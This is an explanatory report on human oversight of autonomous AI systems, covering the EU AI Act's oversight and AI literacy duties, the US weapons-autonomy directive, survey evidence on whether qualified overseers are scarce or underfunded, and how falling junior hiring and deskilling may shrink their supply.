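# The shortage of people qualified to supervise autonomous AI systems, and what it does to oversight

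## What the law expects of human overseers

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people monitor an AI system at work and correct, override or stop it when it goes wrong. The European Union requires it by law for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medicine, and the US Department of Defense has its own rule for weapons. The people who drafted these rules assumed that competent overseers would be available. There may not be enough of them, at least at the pay employers offer, and any shortage matters more as AI systems act for longer on their own. How serious the shortage is depends on what the job involves and how much the rules require of the people who do it.

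An autonomous AI system takes a series of actions or decisions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars and software agents, which are programs that receive a goal in ordinary language and then write code, send messages or change files until they have finished. A person can reject a system's recommendation before it has any effect, but an autonomous system's actions take effect unless somebody notices in time.

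An overseer is a person assigned to monitor an AI system and to correct, override or stop it when needed, while a user works with the system to do some other task. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats these as roles that one person can combine. A radiologist who reads scans with an AI tool is a user, and acts as an overseer when rejecting one of the tool's findings. An overseer does not have to be a professional. One of the paper's worked cases is an insulin pump that adjusts the background dose by itself, often while the patient sleeps. The patient usually oversees the pump from hour to hour, though sometimes a parent or school nurse does, and whoever oversees it has full authority to switch the automation off.

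### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues, twenty researchers in fields from computer science to psychology and law, define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It requires one or more people to monitor the system's operation and output, and to intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. They consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe.

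Oversight is "deliberate" only if an organisation designates people, trains them and gives them a place in its structure, so someone who just happens to sit near the machine does not count. "Effective" is harder to define because it covers jobs of very different difficulty, and a person qualified for the easiest may be unqualified for the hardest. The easiest is handover, where a person takes control once the system fails or reaches the edge of what it can do. Detecting errors in a system that seems to be running normally is harder. The hardest is what the researchers call synergy, where the overseer corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, well enough that person and machine together outperform either one separately.

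In every version, the overseer needs to understand the system well enough to recognise when to act, and to have enough power over it to do so. To understand what is happening, the overseer has to receive the relevant signs, notice them and read them correctly, and even a good specialist can miss a sign buried in a log file or on a cluttered screen. Power requires permission to intervene, the skill and willingness to do it, and an option that is still available at that moment and has acceptable consequences. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, which creates an illusion of control.

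The framework spreads this work over at least three layers. In real-time oversight, people watch single outputs as they occur and halt, change or override them. Systemic oversight means tracking the system's behaviour over many cases, so as to recalibrate, redesign or retrain it. Compliance oversight means checking that the system and its operators keep to laws and contracts. (The paper's definition has compliance officers monitoring "in real-time", which sits oddly with its own examples of patient reports and audits.)

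A hospital case shows how the layers fit together. An AI tool examines CT scans of the head for bleeding, flags suspicious regions, gives a probability and moves urgent cases up the radiologist's list. Gaube and colleagues assign the oversight of it as follows:

| Layer | Who does it | What they need to know | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reporting the scan | How to read head CTs; the tool's intended use, limits and typical failures | Ignore, correct or override an output; escalate the case at once |
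| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety and quality teams, system designers | Clinical risk assessment; audit and incident investigation; how the tool behaves | Restrict or suspend the tool; require an update or retraining |
| Compliance | Regulators, compliance officers, accreditation bodies | Regulation, auditing, safety evaluation | Require retraining, restrict deployment, impose sanctions, withdraw certification |

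Suppose the tool tends to miss bleeds in patients who have recently had surgery, a group on which the researchers expect such tools to do badly. The radiologist catches one miss, overrides the tool and writes a correct report, but nobody can tell from a single scan whether the error is part of a pattern. The safety team finds the pattern in months of logs, and the clinical lead suspends the tool for those patients and informs the vendor. If the vendor does nothing, a regulator can order retraining or withdraw the certificate.

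None of these people can easily stand in for the others. A hospital with plenty of radiologists may still have nobody who can spot drift, the gradual change in a model's performance as patients, scanners or procedures change. Naming more overseers is not enough either. When the researchers applied their template to a hiring system, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that each would leave the problem to the other. They also concede that real-time oversight, the layer they mainly write about, may be infeasible where several AI agents interact. Such systems may need limits that engineers build in before deployment.

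### The duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, an EU regulation in force since August 2024, applies its human oversight duties to high-risk AI systems. A system can qualify as high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and parts of education, or if it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, such as a medical device. Even a simple program that scores job applicants is therefore high-risk. Autonomy alone does not make a system high-risk, so a software agent that maintains a shop's website falls outside the category however long it runs unattended.

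The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. The *Article 26* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses the system under its own authority. That definition has an exception, quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, for personal, non-professional activity, so a parent running a child's insulin pump at home has none of a deployer's duties.

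Providers come first. Under the text on the page for the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must also supply it in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
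- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

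The list matches the framework's two needs, knowledge and power, quite closely. Understanding, awareness of bias and interpretation are kinds of knowledge, while overriding and halting are kinds of power. Engineers can build the power into the product. A provider can support the knowledge with good instructions and a clear display, but the rest depends on the overseer. The clause on automation bias is especially modest because it calls only for awareness of the tendency, not the ability to resist it. Experiments have found the tendency among trained professionals too.

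Article 14 therefore regulates the product. A provider could comply by building a system that a well-trained person could oversee effectively, even if the customer employs no such person.

The deployer has the duty to find that person. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and must give them the necessary support. That single sentence is the Act's central provision on the quality of overseers. Deployers must also monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend its use and notify the authorities when they have reason to think it presents a risk. These tasks belong to the systemic and compliance layers. But the competence requirement applies to people assigned to "human oversight", and it is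 unclear whether an analyst who reviews the logs once a month counts as one of them.

### What changed in 2026

Article 4 of the Act deals with AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge people need to make informed decisions about AI. It covers providers and deployers of AI systems generally, so it applies to the software agents that Articles 14 and 26 do not cover. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission says national market surveillance authorities enforce it.

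Published accounts of the AI literacy duty in Article 4 differ because its wording changed in the summer of 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy* reproduces the original text, which obliged providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others operating AI on their behalf. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, replaced that text. Providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" of the same people, but need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. *AI literacy*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the new version, while the Commission page that gives the starting date describes the old one.

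The regulation's preamble gives the lawmakers' reasons. Companies had told them that a strict duty to reach a sufficient level would not suit every provider and deployer, and data indicated an extra burden, above all on smaller firms. The European Union moved part of the work to public bodies. The Commission has to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the board of national representatives that advises on the Act has to adopt recommendations with common objectives. The change may have weakened the duty less than it first appears, since "to their best extent" already made the old duty one of effort. But because the old text included the word "sufficient", an inspector could at least have asked a company what level it considered sufficient and why. Under the new text, a company can respond by showing that it runs a reasonable course.

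The wording of Articles 14 and 26 is unchanged, but the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems in Annex I products. As of December 2026, no deployer in the EU is yet under the Article 26 duty to assign competent overseers. According to the preamble, the delay is due to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Even after those dates, a grace period covers any type and model of which at least one unit was lawfully on the market beforehand. The provider may keep supplying that model without the new obligations until its design changes significantly.

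The amendment also moved AI in machinery from the Act's direct scope to separate machinery rules, much as cars and aircraft already have their own laws. The plan is to add the Act's requirements to those rules and laws. In both cases, the provisions the preamble lists for transfer include Article 14 but not Article 26. Future driverless vehicles and autonomous machines may therefore have to be designed so that people can oversee them, while the competence of those people is left to other laws, such as Germany's qualification rule for people who supervise driverless vehicles.

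### What "necessary competence" leaves open

These articles do not specify a degree, licence or period of experience for overseers. They also set no ratio of overseers to systems, no maximum shift length and no qualifying examination. Article 26 expressly preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when implementing the provider's oversight measures.

The oversight provisions specify a number of people only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for police, migration, border control and asylum work, where a wrong match can do a person great harm.

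There is a fair case for the vagueness, since a radiologist, a hiring manager and a credit officer need different knowledge, and a single certificate for all three would probably test nothing useful. Article 14 also requires oversight measures to be commensurate with a system's risks, autonomy and context, and a fixed ratio would be too strict for some systems and too lax for others. But the open wording also makes a shortage harder to measure. If the employer decides what competence is "necessary", one who cannot find experts can lower the requirement, and the vacancy then disappears from the statistics while the oversight gets worse.

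Outside testing could stop that, but Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) explain in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* why such testing will be difficult. This short position paper contains no experiments, and it is not an independent second opinion, because Langer and Baum also helped write the framework above. Lazar works at the German Federal Office for Information Security. The paper describes a range of testing methods, from checklists to experiments.

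A checklist turns Article 14 into items that an auditor can tick, such as whether somebody has told the overseer about automation bias, whether the overseer has had training on the system's limits, and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap and resembles the way auditors already check documentation or cybersecurity. However, it records that training took place, not whether anyone learned to catch an error. It is also unclear where the list should end, since one could keep adding items for particular skills, the longest permissible stretch of monitoring, and so on.

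An experiment would measure oversight directly. Overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they detected faulty outputs, intervened when they should have, and overrode the system correctly. This takes money and people trained in empirical research on human behaviour, typically from psychology or human-computer interaction. The results may not apply to other workplaces, and nobody has settled whether a company should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff. If authorities required experiments, people able to test overseers could also be in short supply.

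For some requirements, neither method has a firm standard to measure against. Fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so an overseer who is supposed to catch unfair outputs has no agreed definition to apply. Awareness of one's own automation bias is a psychological state, and no standard yet sets how much awareness is enough. Langer and colleagues conclude that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, particularly when a company justifies it after the fact as the best one possible. Small firms without a compliance department, on the other hand, may hold back from using AI because they cannot tell whether they would be within the law. Standards bodies were working on the problem in 2025. More than a year later, the EU gave the delay in standards as one of its reasons for postponing the high-risk duties.

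They suggest combining the methods and running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. That would help with doubtful cases, but it would do little about the more worrying case where every box is ticked and the overseer still misses the errors.

### A comparison from the US military

Langer and colleagues list Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among other countries with similar but less specific oversight requirements. A closer comparison is the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomy in weapon systems. The Department first issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). Designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. According to the Department's own summary,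 anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must also do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

The directive is more concrete than the AI Act about competence in one respect. It calls for training, doctrine and tactics "applicable to the system in question", so general instruction about AI would not be enough. It also helps that the Department tests the weapon, writes the course and employs the operator, whereas in the EU the provider knows the system and a separate company hires the overseer. But the directive's central standard is no clearer. The Arms Control Association observed that the 2023 revision again did not explain "appropriate levels of human judgment".

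That standard is under review. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Senator Gallego (2026) warned the secretary in a letter about the danger of a hasty update, and asked what safeguards would apply if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The 90 days ended in early September, and no revised directive seems to have appeared since.

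## How many qualified overseers there are

Nobody knows how many people could do the job that Article 26 describes. In surveys of related professions, employers often complain of a shortage, but they use that word for several different problems.

A hospital may struggle to track the performance of its CT tool from month to month for several reasons. The country may have too few people who understand both radiology and statistics. In that case, higher pay won't fill every such post until more people are trained, which takes years. Or enough of them may exist but work for drug companies, and the hospital could hire one if it paid more. Or the hospital may already employ a suitable person but give them only half a day a month for the task and no power to suspend the tool.

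Strictly speaking, a shortage exists when too few competent people are willing, at the pay offered, to do the oversight that the rules require. The hospital with the half-day specialist has no shortage in this sense, though its oversight may be just as poor.

Data on vacancies and pay help distinguish a shortage of qualified people from employers' reluctance to pay for them. Employers competing for scarce candidates advertise, wait a long time to fill posts and raise their offers. Employers who say they need more staff but won't fund the posts advertise little and leave pay unchanged.

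### Why there is no count

Statistical offices count workers by occupation, and the standard classifications have no code for AI overseers. Most overseers do this work as part of another job and are counted under it. A radiologist who rejects an AI tool's finding is counted as a doctor, and an engineer who reviews a software agent's changes is counted as a programmer.

Asking employers would not establish how many qualified overseers there are, because each employer sets its own standard. Two hospitals with identical staff could report quite different numbers. The number needed is just as uncertain, because it depends on how many systems are running and how many one person can supervise.

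The remaining evidence comes from related professions: privacy and security teams, researchers who study AI models, and people who write and enforce company rules on AI.

### AI governance staff

AI governance is the work of setting an organisation's rules for AI, assessing the risks of each use and checking that staff comply. In spring 2024 the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) surveyed people in 45 countries and territories about it. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 10 of 671 respondents thought their organisation would need no additional AI governance staff in the next twelve months. The other 98% expected to need more, and the average was 9.8 people. But only 8% said their organisation was recruiting AI governance professionals.

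The gap between 98% and 8% is a little smaller than it looks, because the first figure covers need over a year and the second covers recruiting at a single moment. If a vacancy typically stays open for three months, a firm that fills one post a year is recruiting a quarter of the time, so 8% at any moment would mean roughly a third over the year. The report also describes the 9.8 as people whom the organisation will need to "task" with AI governance, which a manager can do by adding the work to an existing employee's job description. Even so, most of these organisations were not trying to hire for the need they reported.

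It is unclear how many respondents had trouble finding qualified people. The report's text gives 23.5%, but its chart of challenges gives 31% for a "shortage of qualified AI professionals", and the report doesn't explain the difference. The higher figure matches an earlier IAPP survey, in which 31% cited a lack of qualified AI governance professionals, so there is no sign that the problem was getting worse. In the report's chart, more respondents cited a poor understanding of AI in their organisation (49%), a poor understanding of compliance duties (49%) and too few resources for the work (37%).

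These answers come from individuals who chose to respond, and they predate the AI Act's entry into force. They also describe people who work at some distance from the AI systems. Sentinella and colleagues found that primary responsibility for AI governance most often lay with the privacy function (22%) or with legal and compliance (22%), followed by IT (17%). In the hospital, such a person might approve the purchase of the CT tool and file its risk assessment without ever seeing a scan. This compliance oversight is weak evidence of whether the radiologist can catch a bleed the tool misses.

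### Privacy and security teams

Companies often hand AI governance to the privacy team they already have. In the earlier IAPP survey, 57% of privacy functions had taken on additional responsibility for it. Privacy teams may be shrinking. ISACA (2026), an association for people who work in IT audit, security and privacy, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals and found that the median team size had fallen from eight to five in a year. Of those surveyed, 47% said technical roles on their team were understaffed, and 37% said the same of legal and compliance roles. Half expected a smaller budget over the following year.

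The median's fall from eight to five is so steep that a change in who answered probably explains some of it. A few hundred more replies from small firms would lower the median even if nobody lost a job. The expected budget cuts do not depend on that comparison. Meanwhile, there is more to oversee. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) found that 90% of respondents believed employees in their organisation were using AI.

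Cybersecurity work is closer to the overseer's job, because many security staff watch live systems, judge alerts and can cut off a machine that misbehaves. The largest recent survey of these staff, *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), collected 16,029 responses in July and August 2025. It was run by ISC2, a membership body that certifies security professionals. Respondents most often named AI as a skill their teams needed (41%), followed by cloud security (36%). The share reporting critical or significant skills needs of any kind rose from 44% in 2024 to 59% in 2025.

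"AI skills" is a broad category, however. When ISC2 asked which ones mattered, the most common answer was using AI to detect and respond to threats (42%). Fewer chose defending AI models from attack (35%) or AI governance and policy (30%). An analyst who uses AI to sort alerts will learn something about how it fails, but an employer who wants more such analysts is mostly looking for skilled users. The 41% includes some demand for overseers, but the survey gives no way to measure it separately.

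ISC2 also stopped publishing its best-known number, the "workforce gap", in 2025 because respondents now ranked skills shortages above staff shortages. It had estimated the gap by subtracting the number of professionals at work from the number that respondents said their organisations required. As with the IAPP's 98%, respondents did not have to say what they would pay, so they could report needing staff whose salaries their organisations would not fund.

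The training company SANS rejects the claim that cybersecurity has too few workers. Its report *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), based on about 1,000 respondents, found that 60% of organisations thought their teams lacked the right skills for current threats. A lack of skills would leave the shortage of overseers just as large, because an employee who cannot judge an AI system's output cannot oversee it.

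Job advertisements are better evidence of demand than employers' stated wishes, because an employer who advertises usually intends to hire. According to SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026), the AI Workforce Consortium, an industry group, found AI skills in 28.5% of cybersecurity postings in the G7 countries, up from 14.2% a year earlier. Senior-titled roles grew by 65% and junior ones by 5.9%. In a related survey by the network equipment maker Cisco, 49% of employers struggled to find junior candidates with hands-on experience of AI agents, which is close to what an overseer of autonomous systems needs. Slightly fewer struggled to find candidates with technical depth in security. But a count of postings does not show how long the jobs stayed unfilled, and there seems to be no comparable series for advertisements for AI oversight work.

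### Researchers who study AI models

People also count AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems fail and how to prevent it. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, put the field at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's figures for 2022 were about 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

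The author listed 70 technical organisations and 49 others, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then settled on a number for each. Replying to a reader's question, the author described each number as "an intuitive guess". One reader spotted an organisation that appeared twice, and another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, against the 30 in the dataset. A third noticed that the author's estimates for past years kept rising with each revision, and suggested that the true current total might be 50 to 100% higher than the estimate. The author attributed some of the rise in past estimates to a change in the model. Even if the third reader was right, the technical field had only 900 to 1,200 people worldwide in 2025.

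Most of these researchers train models, test them or study their inner workings in laboratories and institutes. Very few watch a deployed system on behalf of the organisation that uses it, so their number is not a count of the world's overseers. They contribute to oversight indirectly, by discovering failures that overseers need to know about. Some could also design tests of whether overseers notice problems.

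Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, looked for similar skills outside the field, to find out whether IT consultancies employ people who could do technical work in AI assurance (testing, evaluating and auditing AI systems to establish whether they can be trusted). They screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that offered machine-learning services, which together had about 3.27 million employees. Two human reviewers then judged whether each of 585 CVs showed machine-learning research skill. The researchers used those judgements to build and test keyword filters and language-model prompts, and applied the best of them to the consultancies' staff.

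The researchers' central estimate was 1,121 people, about one employee in 2,900. The 80% interval is wide, from 252 to 3,165, partly because qualified people are so rare. The final classifier recognised 79% of the CVs that reviewers had marked as qualified and correctly rejected 92.6% of the rest. Across 3.27 million people, wrongly accepting the other 7.4% produces about 240,000 false positives, against roughly 900 correct finds if the central estimate is right. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction relies on assumptions about how rare such people are in each kind of company. When they applied assumptions suited to consultancies to the AI developer Anthropic, with only keyword data available, they got 9 qualified researchers among 2,000 employees, a result they themselves call implausible.

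A practical trial gives the estimate some support. Schons and colleagues approached 97 companies, including many from outside the consultancy sample, about a two-month engagement. Twenty applied, and eight completed a three-day task, which was to extend a method for making a model "unlearn" part of its knowledge and build it into existing test code. Three did excellently, and two did well enough for a conditional recommendation. Their prices ran from $45 to $350 an hour, and two firms did the trial for free. A buyer with money can therefore hire some capable people, although small firms said they lacked capacity and large ones wanted bigger contracts. Even the best firms preferred to have a senior researcher from outside set the direction.

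Such people could do the systemic part of oversight, such as finding drift in months of logs, but they could not report a head CT scan. The study's funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for AI safety research and could use a list of contractors, but these interests give it more reason to want an accurate number than a large one.

### Scarcity or reluctance to pay

The IAPP survey offers the best view of how hiring relates to money. Overall, 64% of respondents said that their AI governance budget was less than sufficient for their obligations and objectives, and 18% said it was sufficient. The answers vary with the size of the budget:

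| Annual AI governance budget | Recruiting AI governance staff | Budget less than sufficient | Budget sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | 6% | 64% | 12% |
| $100,000 to $999,999 | 13% | 70% | 23% |
| $1 million to $4.9 million | 18% | 55% | 27% |
| Over $5 million | 38% | 31% | 62% |

Organisations with more money recruit more, as one would expect if a lack of money were holding the others back. A budget under $100,000 would not pay for even one person at the salaries that AI governance specialists report. But the bottom row is weak evidence because it may rest on very few answers. Its three percentages are what a group of just 13 organisations would produce if five of them were recruiting. Sentinella and colleagues also found that larger organisations tend to have larger AI governance budgets, and these organisations may recruit more partly because they have more AI to govern.

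Respondents who complained of a shortage of qualified people were especially likely to call their budget insufficient (77%, against 64% overall). The shortage they reported may often have been a lack of money to hire qualified people. But respondents who named any of the other main difficulties were also more likely to be unhappy with their budget, so some may simply have been dissatisfied with everything.

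When ISC2 asked security professionals why their teams had skills needs, 30% said they could not find people with the right skills, 29% said they had no budget to hire enough people, and 10% said they could find the people but not afford them. Respondents could apparently name several causes, so the two money answers cannot simply be added. Still, money seems about as important as scarcity, and it may be more important, since an employer who offers too little can honestly report that nobody suitable applied.

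Cybersecurity pay is not rising as it would if employers were competing for every candidate. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 20% of respondents had received no rise in the past year and 57% had received a rise of between 1 and 9%. In addition, 39% reported a hiring freeze and 24% reported layoffs in their security teams. These figures cover the whole profession, though, and a small group with rare AI skills could be doing far better without noticeably changing them.

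Salaries in AI governance offer some evidence of a shortage. The IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025) surveyed more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries in March and April 2025. The median salary was $123,000 for people who worked only on privacy. It was 23% higher ($151,800) for those who worked only on AI governance and 38% higher ($169,700) for those who did both. In the technology sector, the median for technical AI governance roles was $221,000.

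Scarcity would produce a pay premium, but so would a difference in who holds the jobs. People with AI duties may be more senior, or more of them may work in the United States or for technology companies. The survey also included AI governance salaries for the first time that year, so it shows pay levels but not a trend. Data on pay rises for comparable people, how long vacancies stay open and how many candidates turn down offers would be much better for distinguishing a shortage of qualified people from employers' reluctance to pay more.

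For now, the most plausible reading is that people with both technical and legal knowledge of AI are scarce enough to earn more, but that many of the organisations that say they need them have not budgeted for even one.

Nearly all these figures come from organizations with a commercial interest in the subject. The IAPP offers a certificate called AI Governance Professional, and its workforce report includes a recommendation of the certificate from an executive at the IT firm HCLTech. The report's co-publisher, Credo AI, sells AI governance software. At least 77% of respondents to the salary survey already held an IAPP certificate. The IAPP notes that certificate holders earn more, but acknowledges that this does not prove causation. *ISC2 seeks input from IT pros for AI security certification* (Dubie, 2026) reported in July that ISC2 is developing an AI security certificate. SANS, which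 argues that the problem is a lack of skills rather than headcount, earns its income from skills training.

The IAPP sells certificates, so it gains much more from finding that staff are unqualified than from finding that employers will not fund posts. Its budget figures are therefore more credible than its figures on qualifications, though the latter may still be accurate. Its respondents also don't seem to regard a lack of certificates as the main obstacle. In the earlier survey, 33% cited a lack of professional training and certification, compared with 13% in response to a similar question in spring 2024.

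### Oversight as an extra duty

Of the people covered by these surveys, security professionals who already use AI at work come closest to doing real-time oversight. ISC2 (2026) surveyed 856 of them in May 2026. Over the past year, 65% had spent more time deciding when to trust or act on AI recommendations, and 63% had spent more time reviewing or validating AI outputs. 89% said that AI recommendations had led to incorrect outcomes at their organisation.

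That time seems to come partly from other work, as 48% reported spending less time on tasks that do not involve AI. Validation also seems to add to stress. Among those whom AI had made more stressed, 74% were spending more time on validation, compared with 57% of those whom it had made less stressed. However, stress could also be the cause, because anxious people may check more.

The analysts take on the checking under their existing job titles, whether or not anyone has trained them for it, so the change need not appear in the statistics as new posts. Half of them said that their organisation holds human decision-makers ultimately accountable when an AI-recommended action turns out wrong, while 18% said the responsibility was ambiguous or had no clear owner. An employer can assign that accountability without hiring anyone or freeing up staff time.

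## Why the supply of skilled overseers may shrink

The security analysts, radiologists and software engineers who now check AI's work mostly learned their trades before AI did much of that work. Their successors may not get the same chance, because AI can now do many of the tasks beginners used to learn on. Experienced people may also lose skill once a machine does the work that kept them in practice, which researchers call deskilling.

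### From fewer beginners to fewer experts

A new programmer usually starts with small jobs, such as fixing minor bugs and writing tests, and a senior colleague reviews the results. After some years, the programmer has seen a lot of software fail and can recognise a change that looks fine but will cause trouble later. The person who oversees a firm's software agent needs that ability. But the agent can also do the small jobs, so the firm hires fewer beginners. Nothing goes wrong at first, because the senior staff can still check the agent's work. The firm notices the gap perhaps ten years later, when those staff retire or move on and few people have the experience to replace them.

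A single firm has little reason to prevent the shortage by training beginners, because training costs money now and a competitor can hire the trained person away. If all firms leave the training to one another, they will run short of senior people at about the same time.

The same could happen in other professions. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that junior roles often involve routine research, analysis and writing, which AI can now largely do. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suggest that beginners' tasks would go first because AI may substitute well for codified knowledge, which people write down and teach in courses, but less well for tacit knowledge. The economists' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), describes tacit knowledge as what people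 acquire through practice, mentorship and repeated exposure to real situations.

Overseers need a lot of tacit knowledge. A manual can list the CT tool's known failures, but only someone who has read many scans is likely to spot a failure it doesn't list. If the economists are right, AI makes experienced people more valuable while removing the jobs where people gain that experience.

### What the employment data show

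Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used US payroll records from ADP for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three.

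Employment of young people in the exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers (89/110 = 0.81). This is the paper's headline figure. Roughly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19% of the exposed jobs have disappeared. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the gap among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring rather than from people leaving or losing their jobs. Both findings are consistent with a shrinking pipeline.

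Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Some of the trends diverged before ChatGPT existed. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the paper, attributed the gap to rising interest rates. That explanation is now weaker because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and remains after controlling for each occupation's exposure to rate rises. The best evidence for AI's involvement is that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist workers.

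The Banque de France's October 2026 post *Generative AI* reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more since late 2022 in occupations whose tasks generative AI can most easily do or assist with. It also reports that total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

Statistics Canada economists, by contrast, examined labour force surveys up to August 2026 and found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased job separations, even among the young (CityNews Toronto, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, 2026). Between the six months before November 2022 and the six months before August 2026, the hiring rate for 15- to 29-year-olds fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. If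 AI were the main cause, one would expect hiring to have fallen more in the second group.

The hiring rate in Canada's coding-intensive jobs fell by about a quarter, from 2.5% to 1.9%. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, points out that the rate had risen above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may simply have hired too many people during the pandemic.

The Canadian and US results are less contradictory than they look. The Canadian age group runs from 15 to 29, so it includes teenagers working in shops and restaurants as well as new graduates, and the average could hide a decline among the graduates. The US sample covers only full-time workers and overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so the gap may be smaller in the economy as a whole.

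Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, also found little effect. Unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026 did not rise significantly relative to earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. However, unemployment is a poor measure of whether people are gaining the right experience, because a computing graduate who takes a warehouse job counts as employed but doesn't learn how software fails.

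### Students who stay away

The supply of overseers can also shrink because fewer people study computing. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows that enrolment in computer and information science fell in a year by 12.4% at four-year US colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% at graduate level. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%. These figures are preliminary, and final ones are due in January. Because enrolment covers students in every year of a course, a 12% fall in one year means either that the incoming class was much smaller than the one that left or that many students switched subject.

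Enrolment in health subjects rose over the same period, by 6.2% at four-year colleges. So the decline may reduce the future supply of people who can oversee software agents, but not the supply of clinicians who oversee medical AI.

A forecast that AI will replace a profession can shrink the supply of overseers even if it turns out to be wrong. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon replace them. Ten years later that advice looks premature, Price (2026) writes in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, a commentary for the US research institute RAND. If medical schools had followed it, hospitals would now be short of the radiologists who are supposed to overrule the CT tool.

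These studies count jobs, hires and students, but don't measure skill at oversight. The inference that fewer beginners will lead to worse oversight rests on several assumptions. One is that people become good overseers by working as junior programmers or analysts, rather than through some other training. Another is that a smaller intake will produce fewer experts, although a larger share of the intake might stay in the profession. The data also don't show the number of experienced people falling yet. If the supply of new experts is shrinking, most of the effect on oversight will come in the 2030s.

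### Bainbridge's irony

Deskilling could work much faster, because it affects people who are already in the job. Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic argument in "Ironies of Automation" (*Automatica*, 1983). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises it and applies it to software agents.

The argument starts with a machine that does a task well most of the time, while the operator who used to do the task watches. With less practice, the operator's skill declines. The operator also loses track of what is going on, because attention wanders more easily when watching a process than when controlling it. The operator still has to step in when something happens that the machine cannot handle. These cases are rare and often difficult, so the operator faces the hardest part of the work with little practice. A better machine makes this worse, because the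 operator steps in less often and is less prepared each time.

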